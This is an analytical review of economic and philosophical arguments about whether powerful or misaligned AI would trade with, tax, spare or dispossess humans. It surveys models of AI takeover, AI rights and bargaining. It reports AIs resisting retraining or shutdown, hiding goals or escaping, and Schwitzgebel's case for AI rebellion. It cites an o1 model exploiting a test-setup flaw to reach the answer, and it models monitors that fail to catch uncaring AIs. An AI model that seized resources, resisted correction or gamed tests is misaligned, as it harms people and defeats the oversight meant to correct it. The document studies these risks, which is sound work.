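Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to creating willing servants, even when they are happy and free to leave. He borrows a story about a dean who hypnotizes a relaxed student into becoming as hardworking as a classmate. The two students now want the same things, but only the classmate governs her own life, so it matters where a person's desires came from. Bales thinks giving a mind its desires because they serve its creator impairs its autonomy, whatever those desires are.

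Bales writes about minds that want only to serve. He suspects that designed minds can be autonomous if their makers choose goals for the minds' own good and leave them real freedom to pursue those goals. The minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe would have lives and projects of their own, so his objection applies less strongly to them. It still partly applies, because designers would make them respect human property mainly to protect humans. Bales also accepts that other considerations can outweigh his objection, and preventing a war between humans and digital minds might be important enough to do so.

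Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that AIs with humanlike moral standing should have enough self-respect to put their own interests first when the stakes justify it, and to rebel, even violently, if humans oppress them badly enough. This demand is harder to reconcile with the plan. His main example is Klara, the robot companion in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who would gladly die to make a child's life slightly better. He thinks it would be wrong to create someone like her because she can't see that she matters as much as the child. He admits that this argument won't persuade classical utilitarians, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure. Classical utilitarians, who give super-beneficiaries the strongest claim to resources, therefore have the least reason to object to designing them to give some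 up.

A mind that met Schwitzgebel's standard could still accept the compromise. It might think that 0.01% is worth giving up for peace, or that the humans who made digital minds possible deserve a comfortable life. But it would have to be able to refuse, and it probably would refuse if humans kept their share by letting digital minds starve. Designers who followed his advice couldn't guarantee the mind's support, so humans would have to offer terms it had its own reasons to accept.

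## The view that self-interest would lead powerful AI to trade with humans

Designers may fail to make AIs respect human property. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might not care about people at all, but it could still leave them alive and working if it gained more that way. The economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, using theories that economists first developed to explain bandits and kings.

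In Thompson's example, a superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. He considers four situations to find out when it would stop short of taking everything.

### Punishment and escape

He begins with an AI that governments can still punish, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI gains more by stealing than by buying if it gets away with it, but less if people punish it, so it has to judge whether they would. If a theft costs people 50 and punishing it costs them 30, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc at the market price. If punishing costs 70, people do better to put up with the theft, so the AI steals. Humans live best when they can still punish the AI, since they are paid in full for what they sell, but they may have to tolerate many small thefts.

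Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can't stop the local AI from taking all their zinc, but they can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. To keep them from leaving, the local AI may "skim", taking only part of their output each year. They get nothing in return, so they are poorer than they would be under trade, though better off than if they moved.

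This protection is weaker for anyone whose living depends on land, because a farmer who moves can't take the farm along. It also requires a rival that takes less, and the AIs could agree among themselves not to compete.

### One AI that taxes

Even if people have nowhere to go, a single ruling AI might not take everything they produce, because that would leave less to take the next year. Thompson relies here on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a ruler with lasting control of a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce.

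Suppose the AI gains *S* by seizing everything once. People then have less reason to produce, so it gets only *s* in each later year. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* every year. Its patience, *δ*, is a number between 0 and 1: how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. A gain two years away is worth *δ²* as much, and so on. A yearly tax that continues forever is therefore worth

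*T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)*.

Seizing everything is worth *S + δs / (1 − δ)*. The AI does at least as well by taxing if

*T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)*.

Multiplying both sides by *1 − δ* and rearranging gives

*δ(S − s) ≥ S − T*.

The left side is what the AI loses from next year on by seizing everything now, adjusted for its patience. The right side is the extra it gets this year. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes rather than seizes when *δ* is at least 60/95, or about 0.63.

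Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because an AI with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But even a long-lived AI would value future resources less than present ones if it could invest what it seized. At a return of 60% a year, a unit next year would be worth only 0.625 units now, and the AI would seize everything. At 45%, the world economy's growth rate in Hanson's model once machines replace human labour, *δ* would be 0.69, only just high enough.

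An AI that taxed people would leave them enough to keep them producing. That could be more than subsistence, since healthy and educated people produce more. Thompson thinks even an AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and schooling if doing so benefited it in the long run. A taxing AI might also commit to a fixed tax rate, so that people could invest without fear of losing the proceeds. But an AI that cared only about output would have no reason to support someone too old or ill to work.

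Thompson's result also counts against one safety proposal. Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. He warns that if such an AI became very powerful anyway, it would seize everything.

### Payment in advance

In the remaining situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs are competing for the same zinc, so it has no future tax to protect. For this case, Thompson adapts economist Peter Leeson's model of how people in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits.

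People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. So they produce only enough to live on, which isn't worth the trouble of stealing, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI has to wait for delivery, so it accepts only if it is patient enough. If buying from humans is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 40, zinc delivered later has to be worth at least 80% (40/50) as much to it as zinc delivered today.

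| Situation | What humans live on if the AI holds back | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish theft | The market price of what they sell | They lose the stolen goods |
| Humans can move to a rival AI | Their output, minus a regular cut | They lose everything once, then pay a rival's cut |
| One AI rules | Enough to keep them producing | They lose nearly everything, year after year |
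| The AI has one chance to take | The full price, paid in advance | It ignores them, and they live at subsistence |

Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse from each situation to the next, but in his own payoffs, people who sell on credit earn as much as people protected by a government. That seems too good for people facing an AI they can't resist, and it depends on what the game leaves out. An AI strong enough to steal zinc could presumably also take back its payment, unless people had already used it up. It might also force them to work. And people can hold out for payment only if they have enough to live on without trading.

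Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and the AI is impatient. However, his analysis doesn't include any cost of keeping humans.

### The cost of leaving humans their land

People who mine zinc also need farmland, water and power. Thompson counts the zinc as a gain to the AI but doesn't subtract what the AI could have done with those resources. He also assumes that human output is worth having. He defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, but as with Smith's argument, this defense works only if the AI is short of something that people don't use.

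To add the missing cost, let *R* be what the AI would gain each year by using humans' land and energy itself. It now has another option, which is to seize everything, get rid of the people and put their land to work from next year on. That is worth *S + δR / (1 − δ)*. The algebra is the same as before, with *R* in place of *s*, so the AI prefers taxing only if

*δ(S − R) ≥ S − T*.

With *S* at 100 and *T* at 40, an *R* of 20 raises the patience required from 0.63 to 0.75, and an *R* of 35 raises it to 0.92. Once *R* reaches 40, no amount of patience is enough, because the AI gets at least as much each year from the land as from taxing the people on it, plus the one-time haul.

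Patience can then become dangerous. Suppose *R* is 50 and the AI would lose 500 by removing humans, because they would fight back or wreck their power stations. For an AI with a *δ* of 0.95, taxing is worth 800 and replacing people 550, so it taxes. For one with a *δ* of 0.99, taxing is worth 4,000 and replacing people 4,550, so it replaces them. The more patient AI accepts the loss of 500 because it gives more weight to the extra 10 a year it would gain later.

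The earlier energy example shows roughly how large *R* could be. An hour of the teacher's work is worth 10 designs, which is the most the AI could get by taxing her for that hour. If anyone can turn energy into more AI, the 10 kWh she uses per working hour would produce 1,000 designs. If chips are scarce, the same energy is worth only 5 designs, and a patient AI could do better by taxing her. Her safety under a selfish ruler therefore depends on the same AI-specific limit as her ability to live on her wages.

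Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing humans make. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from humans, and that they might pay it to limit harms such as pollution. But an AI that doesn't want human products could still want the land used to make them. To pay it, people would also need to have something else it wanted.

### Making trade worth more than war

Thompson asks how a superintelligence would use its power over people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask what the law could do earlier, while humans and AIs can still do each other serious harm.

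Today, an AI is the property of the company that built it. If the company finds that the AI has the wrong goals, it will want to retrain it or switch it off. The AI has reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving those goals. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict using invented payoffs.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
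| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with penalties won't help much, since it already expects people to switch it off.

Protecting AIs from harm may not be enough either. Suppose humans keep control of AIs but agree to treat them better. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer this to fighting, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AIs alone. Both can get enough if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to break the agreement later, because everything they give the AIs comes out of their own share.

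Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for the design of a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

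This calculation ignores patience. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but that isn't always true. If *δ* is now the AI's patience from one exchange to the next, trading forever is worth *3 / (1 − δ)*, which is less than 5,000 if *δ* is below 0.9994. At one exchange a day, the AI would have to value next year's gains at least about 80% as much as this year's for trade to be worth 5,000. With more frequent trade, that percentage would be lower.

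Even when trade is worth more than war, an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too. Peace therefore requires each side to believe the other wants it. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs rights would help show this.

Proponents of this view cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace parties or policies. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could replace the other's workers with copies of its own.

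### When the AI has nothing to gain

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their plan fails if humans have nothing to offer. An AI might trade with people for their land or minerals, but only until it had bought what it wanted. After that, trade would continue only if human work were worth something to the AI.

Their example is an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Like Smith, whom they cite, they think it may hire people if it is short of chips, perhaps to look after its servers in return for vaccine formulas. But if it is short of energy, its best option would be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The plan also fails if an AI is so powerful that it could win a war while losing almost nothing and has no use for human help.

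Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. They suggest that a capable AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce resource and humans would be useful again. But an AI that could build fusion reactors could probably build chip factories too, as Newman argued about ordinary investment. Each new factory would make energy scarce again.

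Rights could also help an AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or better hardware. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves without human oversight or keep their activities private. AIs that broke the rules could lose money or be barred from some kinds of business. Humans could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. The system could work by making victory less valuable, even if it couldn't stop the AI.

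They argue that even if AI rights failed to prevent a war, the rights would usually only delay one that would otherwise have started at once, though they accept that the later war could be deadlier. This argument depends heavily on their assumption that both sides would otherwise attack. If engineers could keep misaligned AIs under control for many years, letting those AIs build up wealth would be a much larger risk.

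### Freedom and a social contract

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, took up an early version of Salib and Goldstein's proposal. He expects misaligned AIs to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. If people can modify or delete such an AI whenever it reveals its goals, it has a strong reason to hide them or try to escape. Letting it own property and sell its work would allow it to pursue those goals openly. For example, a paperclip-maximizer of roughly human ability would risk deactivation if it stole, but it could get a job and buy paperclips with its wages.

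He adds that this would cost little if AIs turned out to be well aligned, because they could give their earnings to humans. He would also keep some controls on AIs and would not grant every right they ask for.

A reader replying to *Consider granting AIs freedom* compared the plan to stopping burglars from sneaking around by handing them the money. Whatever the law forbids, some AIs will gain by secretly doing it. An AI that can own property can make more paperclips, but one that can also start a pandemic without getting caught might make more still. Like Filan, the reader thought AIs could agree among themselves to take what humans own. Humans could try to bargain, but they would be paying to be left alone, and the terms would get worse as they had less to offer.

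Barnett answered that humans will control most of the physical world at first, so an AI that started a pandemic would risk severe retaliation. Later, harming humans would be easier but also less useful. He pointed out that people today rarely have reason to attack hunter-gatherers, because hunter-gatherers don't stand in their way. He thought that even if AIs extorted humans, humans would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, since AI would make the economy so much larger. He expected humans to get something like a "comfortable retirement", though he admitted he hadn't fully defended this.

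The comparison with hunter-gatherers is less reassuring given that settlers took Indigenous people's land simply because they wanted it. Barnett also thinks wages will probably fall below subsistence within a century. If they do, AIs will have little to gain from human work, and the retirement he hopes for will depend on AIs respecting human property for some other reason.

In *Against Coercion* (November 2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya proposed a broader agreement, which she calls a "synthetic social contract". It would give AIs that qualify as agents two basic rights: legal protection that makes deleting them a crime, and ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) and the computing resources they need to exist. In return, AIs would pay taxes, answer for their crimes and contribute to science and the economy. Humans would provide energy, chips and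 working institutions. Both sides would extend trust gradually.

Sekatskaya thinks the main reason a superintelligence would take over is that humans can turn it off, so it would have much less reason to take over once its existence was secure. This leaves out the other motive, that it could use what humans have. The right to computing resources she proposes could increase competition for chips and electricity, because each copy of an AI would add a permanent claim to them. She leaves the question of how to count and treat copies to later debate.

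Sekatskaya gives several reasons why AIs might keep the contract. They may have absorbed some human values from their training, and they could police one another, since each would want protection from an AI that tried to dominate the rest. They would also depend on people to maintain power grids and supply chains. She accepts that robots might eventually do all of this work, but argues that starting a war would still put an AI's own existence at risk. She concedes that no contract can guarantee peace.

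## The view that trade cannot protect humans once AI does not need them

Salib and Goldstein's trade rights protect people only while AIs gain something from humans or fear what humans could do to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects neither to be true of a superintelligence. He argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that it would then take even resources that make almost no difference to it. Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* to work out how long humans could rely on being needed, and how much an AI would have to care about them after that.

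### The price of a little sunlight

A superintelligence that left Earth its sunlight would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of this loss is not a reason to accept it. Bernard Arnault could easily spend $77 of his fortune on a cookie, but he would have to want the cookie. Likewise, a superintelligence that cared nothing about people would have nothing to weigh against even the tiny gain from taking Earth's sunlight.

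Humans might offer to pay for the sunlight with their work. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from it, he won't pay that much when he can buy one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence likewise wouldn't pay humans more than it would spend doing the work itself.

Comparative advantage doesn't help here, because it concerns who should do which work, not who gets more out of land or sunlight. Humans, like the teacher with her 10 kWh, would probably produce far less from the same sunlight than the AI could.

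This reasoning holds if a superintelligence cares about nothing human, can always use more energy, and can take Earth's share without a damaging fight. People who expect humanity to survive usually reject one of these assumptions.

### Would slight care be enough?

If Earth's sunlight costs an AI so little, even very slight concern for people might lead the AI to spare it. An AI willing to spend a billionth of its income on human survival could pay for the sunlight with less than half of that amount. Humans already spend small sums on the survival of animals they have no use for.

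But sunlight may not be the main thing AIs would have to give up to keep humans alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how AIs could kill people as a side effect of expanding their industry, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking apart the biosphere for energy and materials. People would survive only if the AIs cared enough to keep them alive during this expansion. If that meant building more slowly, an AI in a race with its rivals might not be willing to do it.

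Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI has to care about people in the right way, which is much harder to achieve than care of some kind. Even people who love nature might alter mosquitoes to stop them killing children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to alter them too. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

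Yudkowsky and Soares's examples illustrate what could go wrong, but they aren't evidence of how likely a bad outcome is. An AI that learned from human writing would probably know what people mean by a good life, which makes the stranger misunderstandings less likely, but that knowledge wouldn't make it want to provide one. If an AI cared slightly about people, that would therefore be a reason to think some might survive, but a much weaker reason to think they would live well.

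### When both sides can gain

Mohseni considers a world with one unit of resources, such as land and energy. Humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. With human help, the AI produces *κ(1 − x)* of whatever it wants, where *κ* is its capability, or output per unit of resources. Without human help, it produces only a fraction *θ* of what the same resources would yield with it. *θ* ranges from 0, for an AI that can do nothing without people, to 1, for an AI that doesn't need them. Humans can help only if their share is at least *x̄*, the minimum needed to sustain their labour and institutions.

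Mohseni measures human welfare as *1 − e^(−sx)*, where *x* is the share of resources humans have and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, humans have all the resources and both *x* and *s* are 1, so their welfare is *1 − e^(−1)*, or about 0.632. If AI makes their resources *s* times as productive, they can reach the same welfare with a share of 1/*s*, which Mohseni calls *x_h*. For example, if *s* is 10, humans are as well off as before with a tenth of the resources.

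An AI that doesn't care about people compares what it gets with and without them. If it keeps all the resources and does without human help, it produces *κθ*. If it gives humans a share *x* in return for their help, it produces *κ(1 − x)*. Helping humans pays only if *x* is less than *1 − θ*. Humans need more than *x_h* to gain, and at least *x̄* to be of any use. Both sides can therefore gain only if

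*θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)*.

With *s* at 10 and *x̄* no larger than a tenth, *θ* has to be below 0.9.

| AI's output without human help (*θ*) | Share it could give humans before losing by the deal | Share humans need | Can both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| 85% | 15% | 10% | Yes |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | No |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | No |

Greater capability does not by itself give an AI more reason to keep humans well off, because it raises what the AI can produce both with humans and without them. A highly capable AI that needed people to make its chips could have good reason to keep them well off, while a much weaker one that maintained itself would have none. Mohseni therefore suggests measuring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires humans, as well as how capable the AI is.

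He assumes rather than proves that AI's dependence on humans falls as its capability rises. This seems likely, since AI would no longer need human workers if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. New kinds of human work could slow the decline, but AGI by definition could do that work too.

In the 95% row, humans still add 5% to what the AI can produce, so they have something worth selling, as expected from Smith's argument, but they can't sell it for the tenth of the resources they need. Biologists have found a similar limit in partnerships between species. Mitochondria supply energy to the cells that contain them and have lasted in most complex life, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done.

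### What a bargain guarantees

Even if a deal would benefit both sides, they may agree on one that is worse for humans. In bargaining theory, the outcome depends on each side's fallback, which is what it would have without a deal. Humans' fallback could be much worse than their life before AI, because they might lose a war, or an AI might outbid them for land and energy.

Mohseni uses a standard rule, based on the work of the mathematician John Nash, for predicting the deal. It picks the share that maximizes

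*(human gain)^(1−p) × (AI gain)^p*,

where each side's gain is how much better it does than its fallback and *p* is the AI's bargaining power. As *p* approaches 1, the AI pays humans only enough to keep them working, or enough to match their fallback if that is higher.

Suppose *s* is 10 and humans need a twentieth of the resources to keep working. At that share their welfare is 0.39, compared with 0.632 before AI. If a breakdown would leave them with half their old welfare, or 0.32, they accept 0.39. That makes them 38% worse off than before AI, even if the AI can do nothing without them. Thompson's tax-collecting AI would leave people in much the same position.

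Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that benefited both sides existed in 62% of them, but humans ended up better off under an uncaring AI in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is, but they show that being needed often does not help people who bargain badly.

A reader replying to *Consider granting AIs freedom* warned that an agreement can be a form of extortion. If people pay an AI not to start a pandemic, the deal is a success under bargaining theory, but the AI could come back five minutes later and ask for more.

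Humans can also weaken their own position by competing with each other. Suppose the AI needs a mineral that either of two identical towns can supply, and each town would have a welfare of 0.3 without a deal. If one asks for 0.5, the other can ask for 0.4, and so on until the price falls to 0.3. The towns would do better by bargaining together, as a cartel or a union does. Competition among AIs raises humans' share, but only as far as *1 − θ*, which is 40% of the resources when *θ* is 0.6 and 1% when it is 0.99.

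Most people might therefore lose out even if a few keep their leverage. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as chips. Until *θ* passes 0.92, this group stays better off than before AI even if the AI doesn't care about them. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal to stay better off when *θ* is only 0.5. The difference comes from Mohseni's assumption that the majority bargains less effectively and has more to lose from a breakdown. When he gives both groups the same bargaining ability and the same potential loss, the majority doesn't need the AI's care at a *θ* of 0.5 either.

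Property rights also affect the fallback. If the AI lets humans keep everything they need, their fallback is at least their no-trade floor, and they can refuse a bad deal. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing in that case, even after the AI stopped needing them. His pessimism about human welfare assumes that the AI wants what they have and can take it or outbid them for it.

### Threats instead of usefulness

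Humans could still have leverage over an AI that didn't need them if they could make it pay for refusing a deal. Let *γ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose in a conflict. An uncaring AI then leaves humans better off than before only if

*x_h < 1 − θ + γ*.

If *θ* is 1, humans need *γ* to be larger than *x_h*. If *s* is 10, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output.

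A threat to destroy output becomes less effective as the AI grows. If people could destroy 50 units, an AI that makes 100 would lose half its output, but one that makes 1,000 would lose only 5%, which wouldn't be enough to deter it. The threat has to grow with the economy. Salib and Goldstein's proposed system for crippling chip production might do this, since a larger AI economy would lose more if chip-making stopped.

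Even an effective threat would give the two sides little reason to keep cooperating, because the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist. The AI would always have a reason to look for ways to disable the system behind the threat.

### How much would the AI have to care?

Once *θ* is 1 and humans can no longer seriously harm the AI's interests, they depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this with *α*, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI puts on human welfare. The AI puts the remaining weight, *1 − α*, on its own output.

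Giving humans the share *x_h* costs the AI *κx_h* of output and provides human welfare of *b_H*, the 0.632 they had before AI. The AI comes out ahead only if *αb_H* is greater than *(1 − α)κx_h*. Rearranging gives the least care that could be enough:

*α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)*.

This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it needs to care about human welfare somewhat more than this, because it stops giving once it values the next bit of resources more than the human welfare that bit would add. The table uses an *s* of 10.

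| AI capability (*κ*) | Minimum care under any bargain | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

Capability matters here, although it cancelled out before, because each unit of resources that a more capable AI gives up costs it more output.

The figure of 0.94 depends on the units used to measure human welfare, so it doesn't mean that the AI has to be 94% benevolent. On a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the minimum at a *κ* of 100 would be 0.14. On any fixed scale, though, the care required rises towards 1 as *κ* grows, and this is the result Mohseni emphasizes.

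The formula also helps explain why people draw such different conclusions from the sunlight example. If humans needed only 4.5 parts in 10 billion of all resources, the minimum care at a *κ* of 100 would be about 7 parts in 100 million. The minimum wouldn't reach one half until *κ* was about 1.4 billion. Slight care could therefore be enough in a solar system already full of solar collectors, but humans would need more while AI was still confined to Earth, where their farms and cities take up a much larger share of what it could use.

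Mohseni's model has a counterpart to Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that an AI might care about humans in the wrong way. Suppose an AI puts a weight of 0.5 on a measurable stand-in for human welfare, but only a tenth of the stand-in reflects actual welfare and the rest never changes. The AI then bargains like one that puts a weight of only 0.09 on human welfare itself. This result may be too optimistic, since pursuing the wrong measure could also harm people.

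AIs that care about humans also have to survive competition with AIs that don't. Suppose caring AIs give 10% of their resources to humans, uncaring ones keep everything, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30% of their resources, uncaring AIs lose 15% on average, so caring AIs multiply faster. If monitors catch only three in ten, the average loss is 9%, and uncaring AIs gradually take over. The risk is greater if the monitors are themselves AIs, because uncaring AIs won't punish each other. Even if caring monitors would catch half of the uncaring AIs they check, uncaring AIs would still take over if they ever made up more than a third of the population.

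### Limited and insatiable goals

The care required approaches 1 only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans. In half of his calculations, Mohseni assumed instead that the value of the AI's output didn't grow with its capability. The required care then never exceeded 0.9, and its median when humans were in the weakest position fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

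Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect at least some insatiable AIs. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training an AI on harder problems teaches it to be persistent. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise in 2024, the target software failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test setup and used it to start a new copy of the software that revealed the answer.

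This example is good evidence of persistence, but not of an endless appetite for resources. As far as anyone can tell, the model was trying to finish a particular task. Companies have strong reasons to build AIs that work hard for customers, but much less reason to build AIs that would try to claim the Sun for themselves.

Yudkowsky also makes a more theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on what companies want. Training may give an AI many goals, and if even one is open-ended, the AI will have some use for more energy. Even an AI with modest goals might find it easiest to meet them by building another AI that doesn't stop. The more AIs there are, the less likely it seems that all of them will be easily satisfied, so people would need the modest ones to restrain the rest.

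An AI may have unwanted goals that take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying such goals, as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously and satisfying the goals wouldn't make it less useful or more ambitious. Refusing could needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an opponent. This approach might work well for an AI that wanted, say, a guarantee that nobody would delete its weights, but it would do little about one that wanted as many paperclips as possible.

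If people want to stay in charge, even an AI with limited goals still has to care about them somewhat. An AI with an easily satisfied goal could leave humans plenty of food and energy, but it would still have a reason to stop them from changing that goal. Mohseni shows that if people place enough value on being able to correct the AI, they can be better off than before only if the AI cares enough about them to accept correction. The better their methods of correction work, the more the AI has to care, because it has more to lose by allowing them.

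Growth could help humans even if AI goals are insatiable. If AI made human resources 1,000 times as productive instead of 10, people would need only a thousandth of the total to live as they did before. At a *κ* of 100, this would lower the minimum care from 0.94 to 0.14. In general, the minimum care stops rising if human productivity grows as fast as AI capability.

Mohseni accepts this point, but growth can't protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them at all, because it wouldn't be willing to give them even a tiny share. People also need physical things like food and energy, and he argues that technology can reduce the amounts they need only up to a point, while an insatiable AI would never stop wanting more.

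### Why a good deal might fall through

Suppose humans have 60 units of income today and an AI has 40. If people let the AI become more powerful, total income will rise to 1,000. A deal that gave humans 100 and the AI 900 would be better for both than today's split. But by then the AI won't need humans, and it may give them only 5. If humans expect this, they will stop the AI from developing further, and both will miss out on the larger income.

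Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. The AI would gain by making a binding promise today, but it would later be powerful enough to break the promise, so humans have no reason to believe it. A well-meaning AI might face this problem as much as a deceptive one if people couldn't tell them apart.

Mohseni calculated how often this would happen in one example, across a range of possible futures. When the AI didn't care about people, humans halted its development in 65% of those futures, even though both sides could have gained by continuing. When the AI's level of care was 0.8, the figure rose to 86%, because the AI already treated humans well and they had more to lose. The problem disappeared only when the level of care exceeded about 0.995. Somewhat better alignment could therefore make people more cautious about going further, and that caution would be justified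 in this example.

The same problem can start a war. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AIs with goals that conflict with ours and roughly human levels of power. War destroys resources, so there is normally a peaceful split that both sides should prefer. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the total, each can expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than that.

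Suppose that this year's resources are worth 100 and all future resources are worth 1,000. Humans have an even chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance later. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. Humans can expect 440 if they fight now. If they wait, the AI could expect 720 from a later war, so it won't leave them more than 280 of the future resources. Even if it gives them all of this year's resources, they end up with at most 380. Humans therefore do better by attacking now, although both sides would do better with an even split of 550 each.

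Goldstein cites similar reasoning in human wars. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia's growing power, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 before Iraq could build a weapon. He thinks AI could make the problem worse because its abilities may improve quickly and in sudden jumps. When power shifts gradually, the rising side can sometimes keep the peace by making concessions as it grows stronger.

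Some compromises would shift the balance of power. An agreement that lets humans switch AIs off would weaken the AIs in every later dispute, and one that lets AIs improve themselves, even a little, would strengthen them. Whichever side gives way would have to worry about what the other will demand next.

Humans and AIs may also disagree about who would win a war. If the war would destroy a fifth of the total, humans who think they have an 80% chance of winning expect to get 64% of the original total, and an AI that thinks it has a 60% chance expects 48%. These shares add up to 112%, so no division can give both sides what they expect from fighting. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because nobody has fought this kind of war before, test scores are a poor guide to military strength, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could defeat them.

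A war between humans and AIs might also be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes kept to obvious boundaries, as the United States and China did when they confined their fighting to Korea, and they can agree to spare each other's civilians. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory to spare, so it is less clear what the two sides could offer each other in return for restraint. Goldstein suggests giving AIs some territory, among other measures, so that they would have more in common with humans.

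He leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than people, since they would have little need to bargain. The wars he describes could therefore happen while AI still depended on humans, which is when trade should protect people best. One of his proposals, limiting increases in AI capability, would give both sides more time to reach an agreement and could also prolong AI's dependence on humans.

Mohseni thinks humans should try to secure commitments while they can still stop AI development, because any terms they negotiate later will reflect the AI's greater power. Those commitments would have to hold against an AI that might eventually outthink its enforcers. He sees the same difficulty in Hanson's proposal to rely on shared law. If humans can no longer enforce the law, he argues, either another AI has to enforce it, and people depend on that AI caring about them, or engineers have to build respect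 for the law into the AI itself, which is a kind of alignment.

This view does not address Assadi's suggestion that AIs would enforce property law to protect themselves from each other. That law could also protect humans, even if nobody enforced it for their sake, provided the AIs couldn't easily exclude them from it.

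## Are humans and AI competing for the same energy, land and materials?

Smith's case for well-paid work depends on AI running short of chips while energy and land are still plentiful. Barnett fears that energy and land will run short instead. A selfish AI's reason to keep people alive also depends on whether chips or energy and land run short first. By 2026 AI was large enough to affect the prices of some things people buy, so there is now some evidence on the question.

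### What a person uses

A human body runs on about 100 watts, all of it from food. The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is as much power as about 10.4 million people get from food. In September the largest was Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts.

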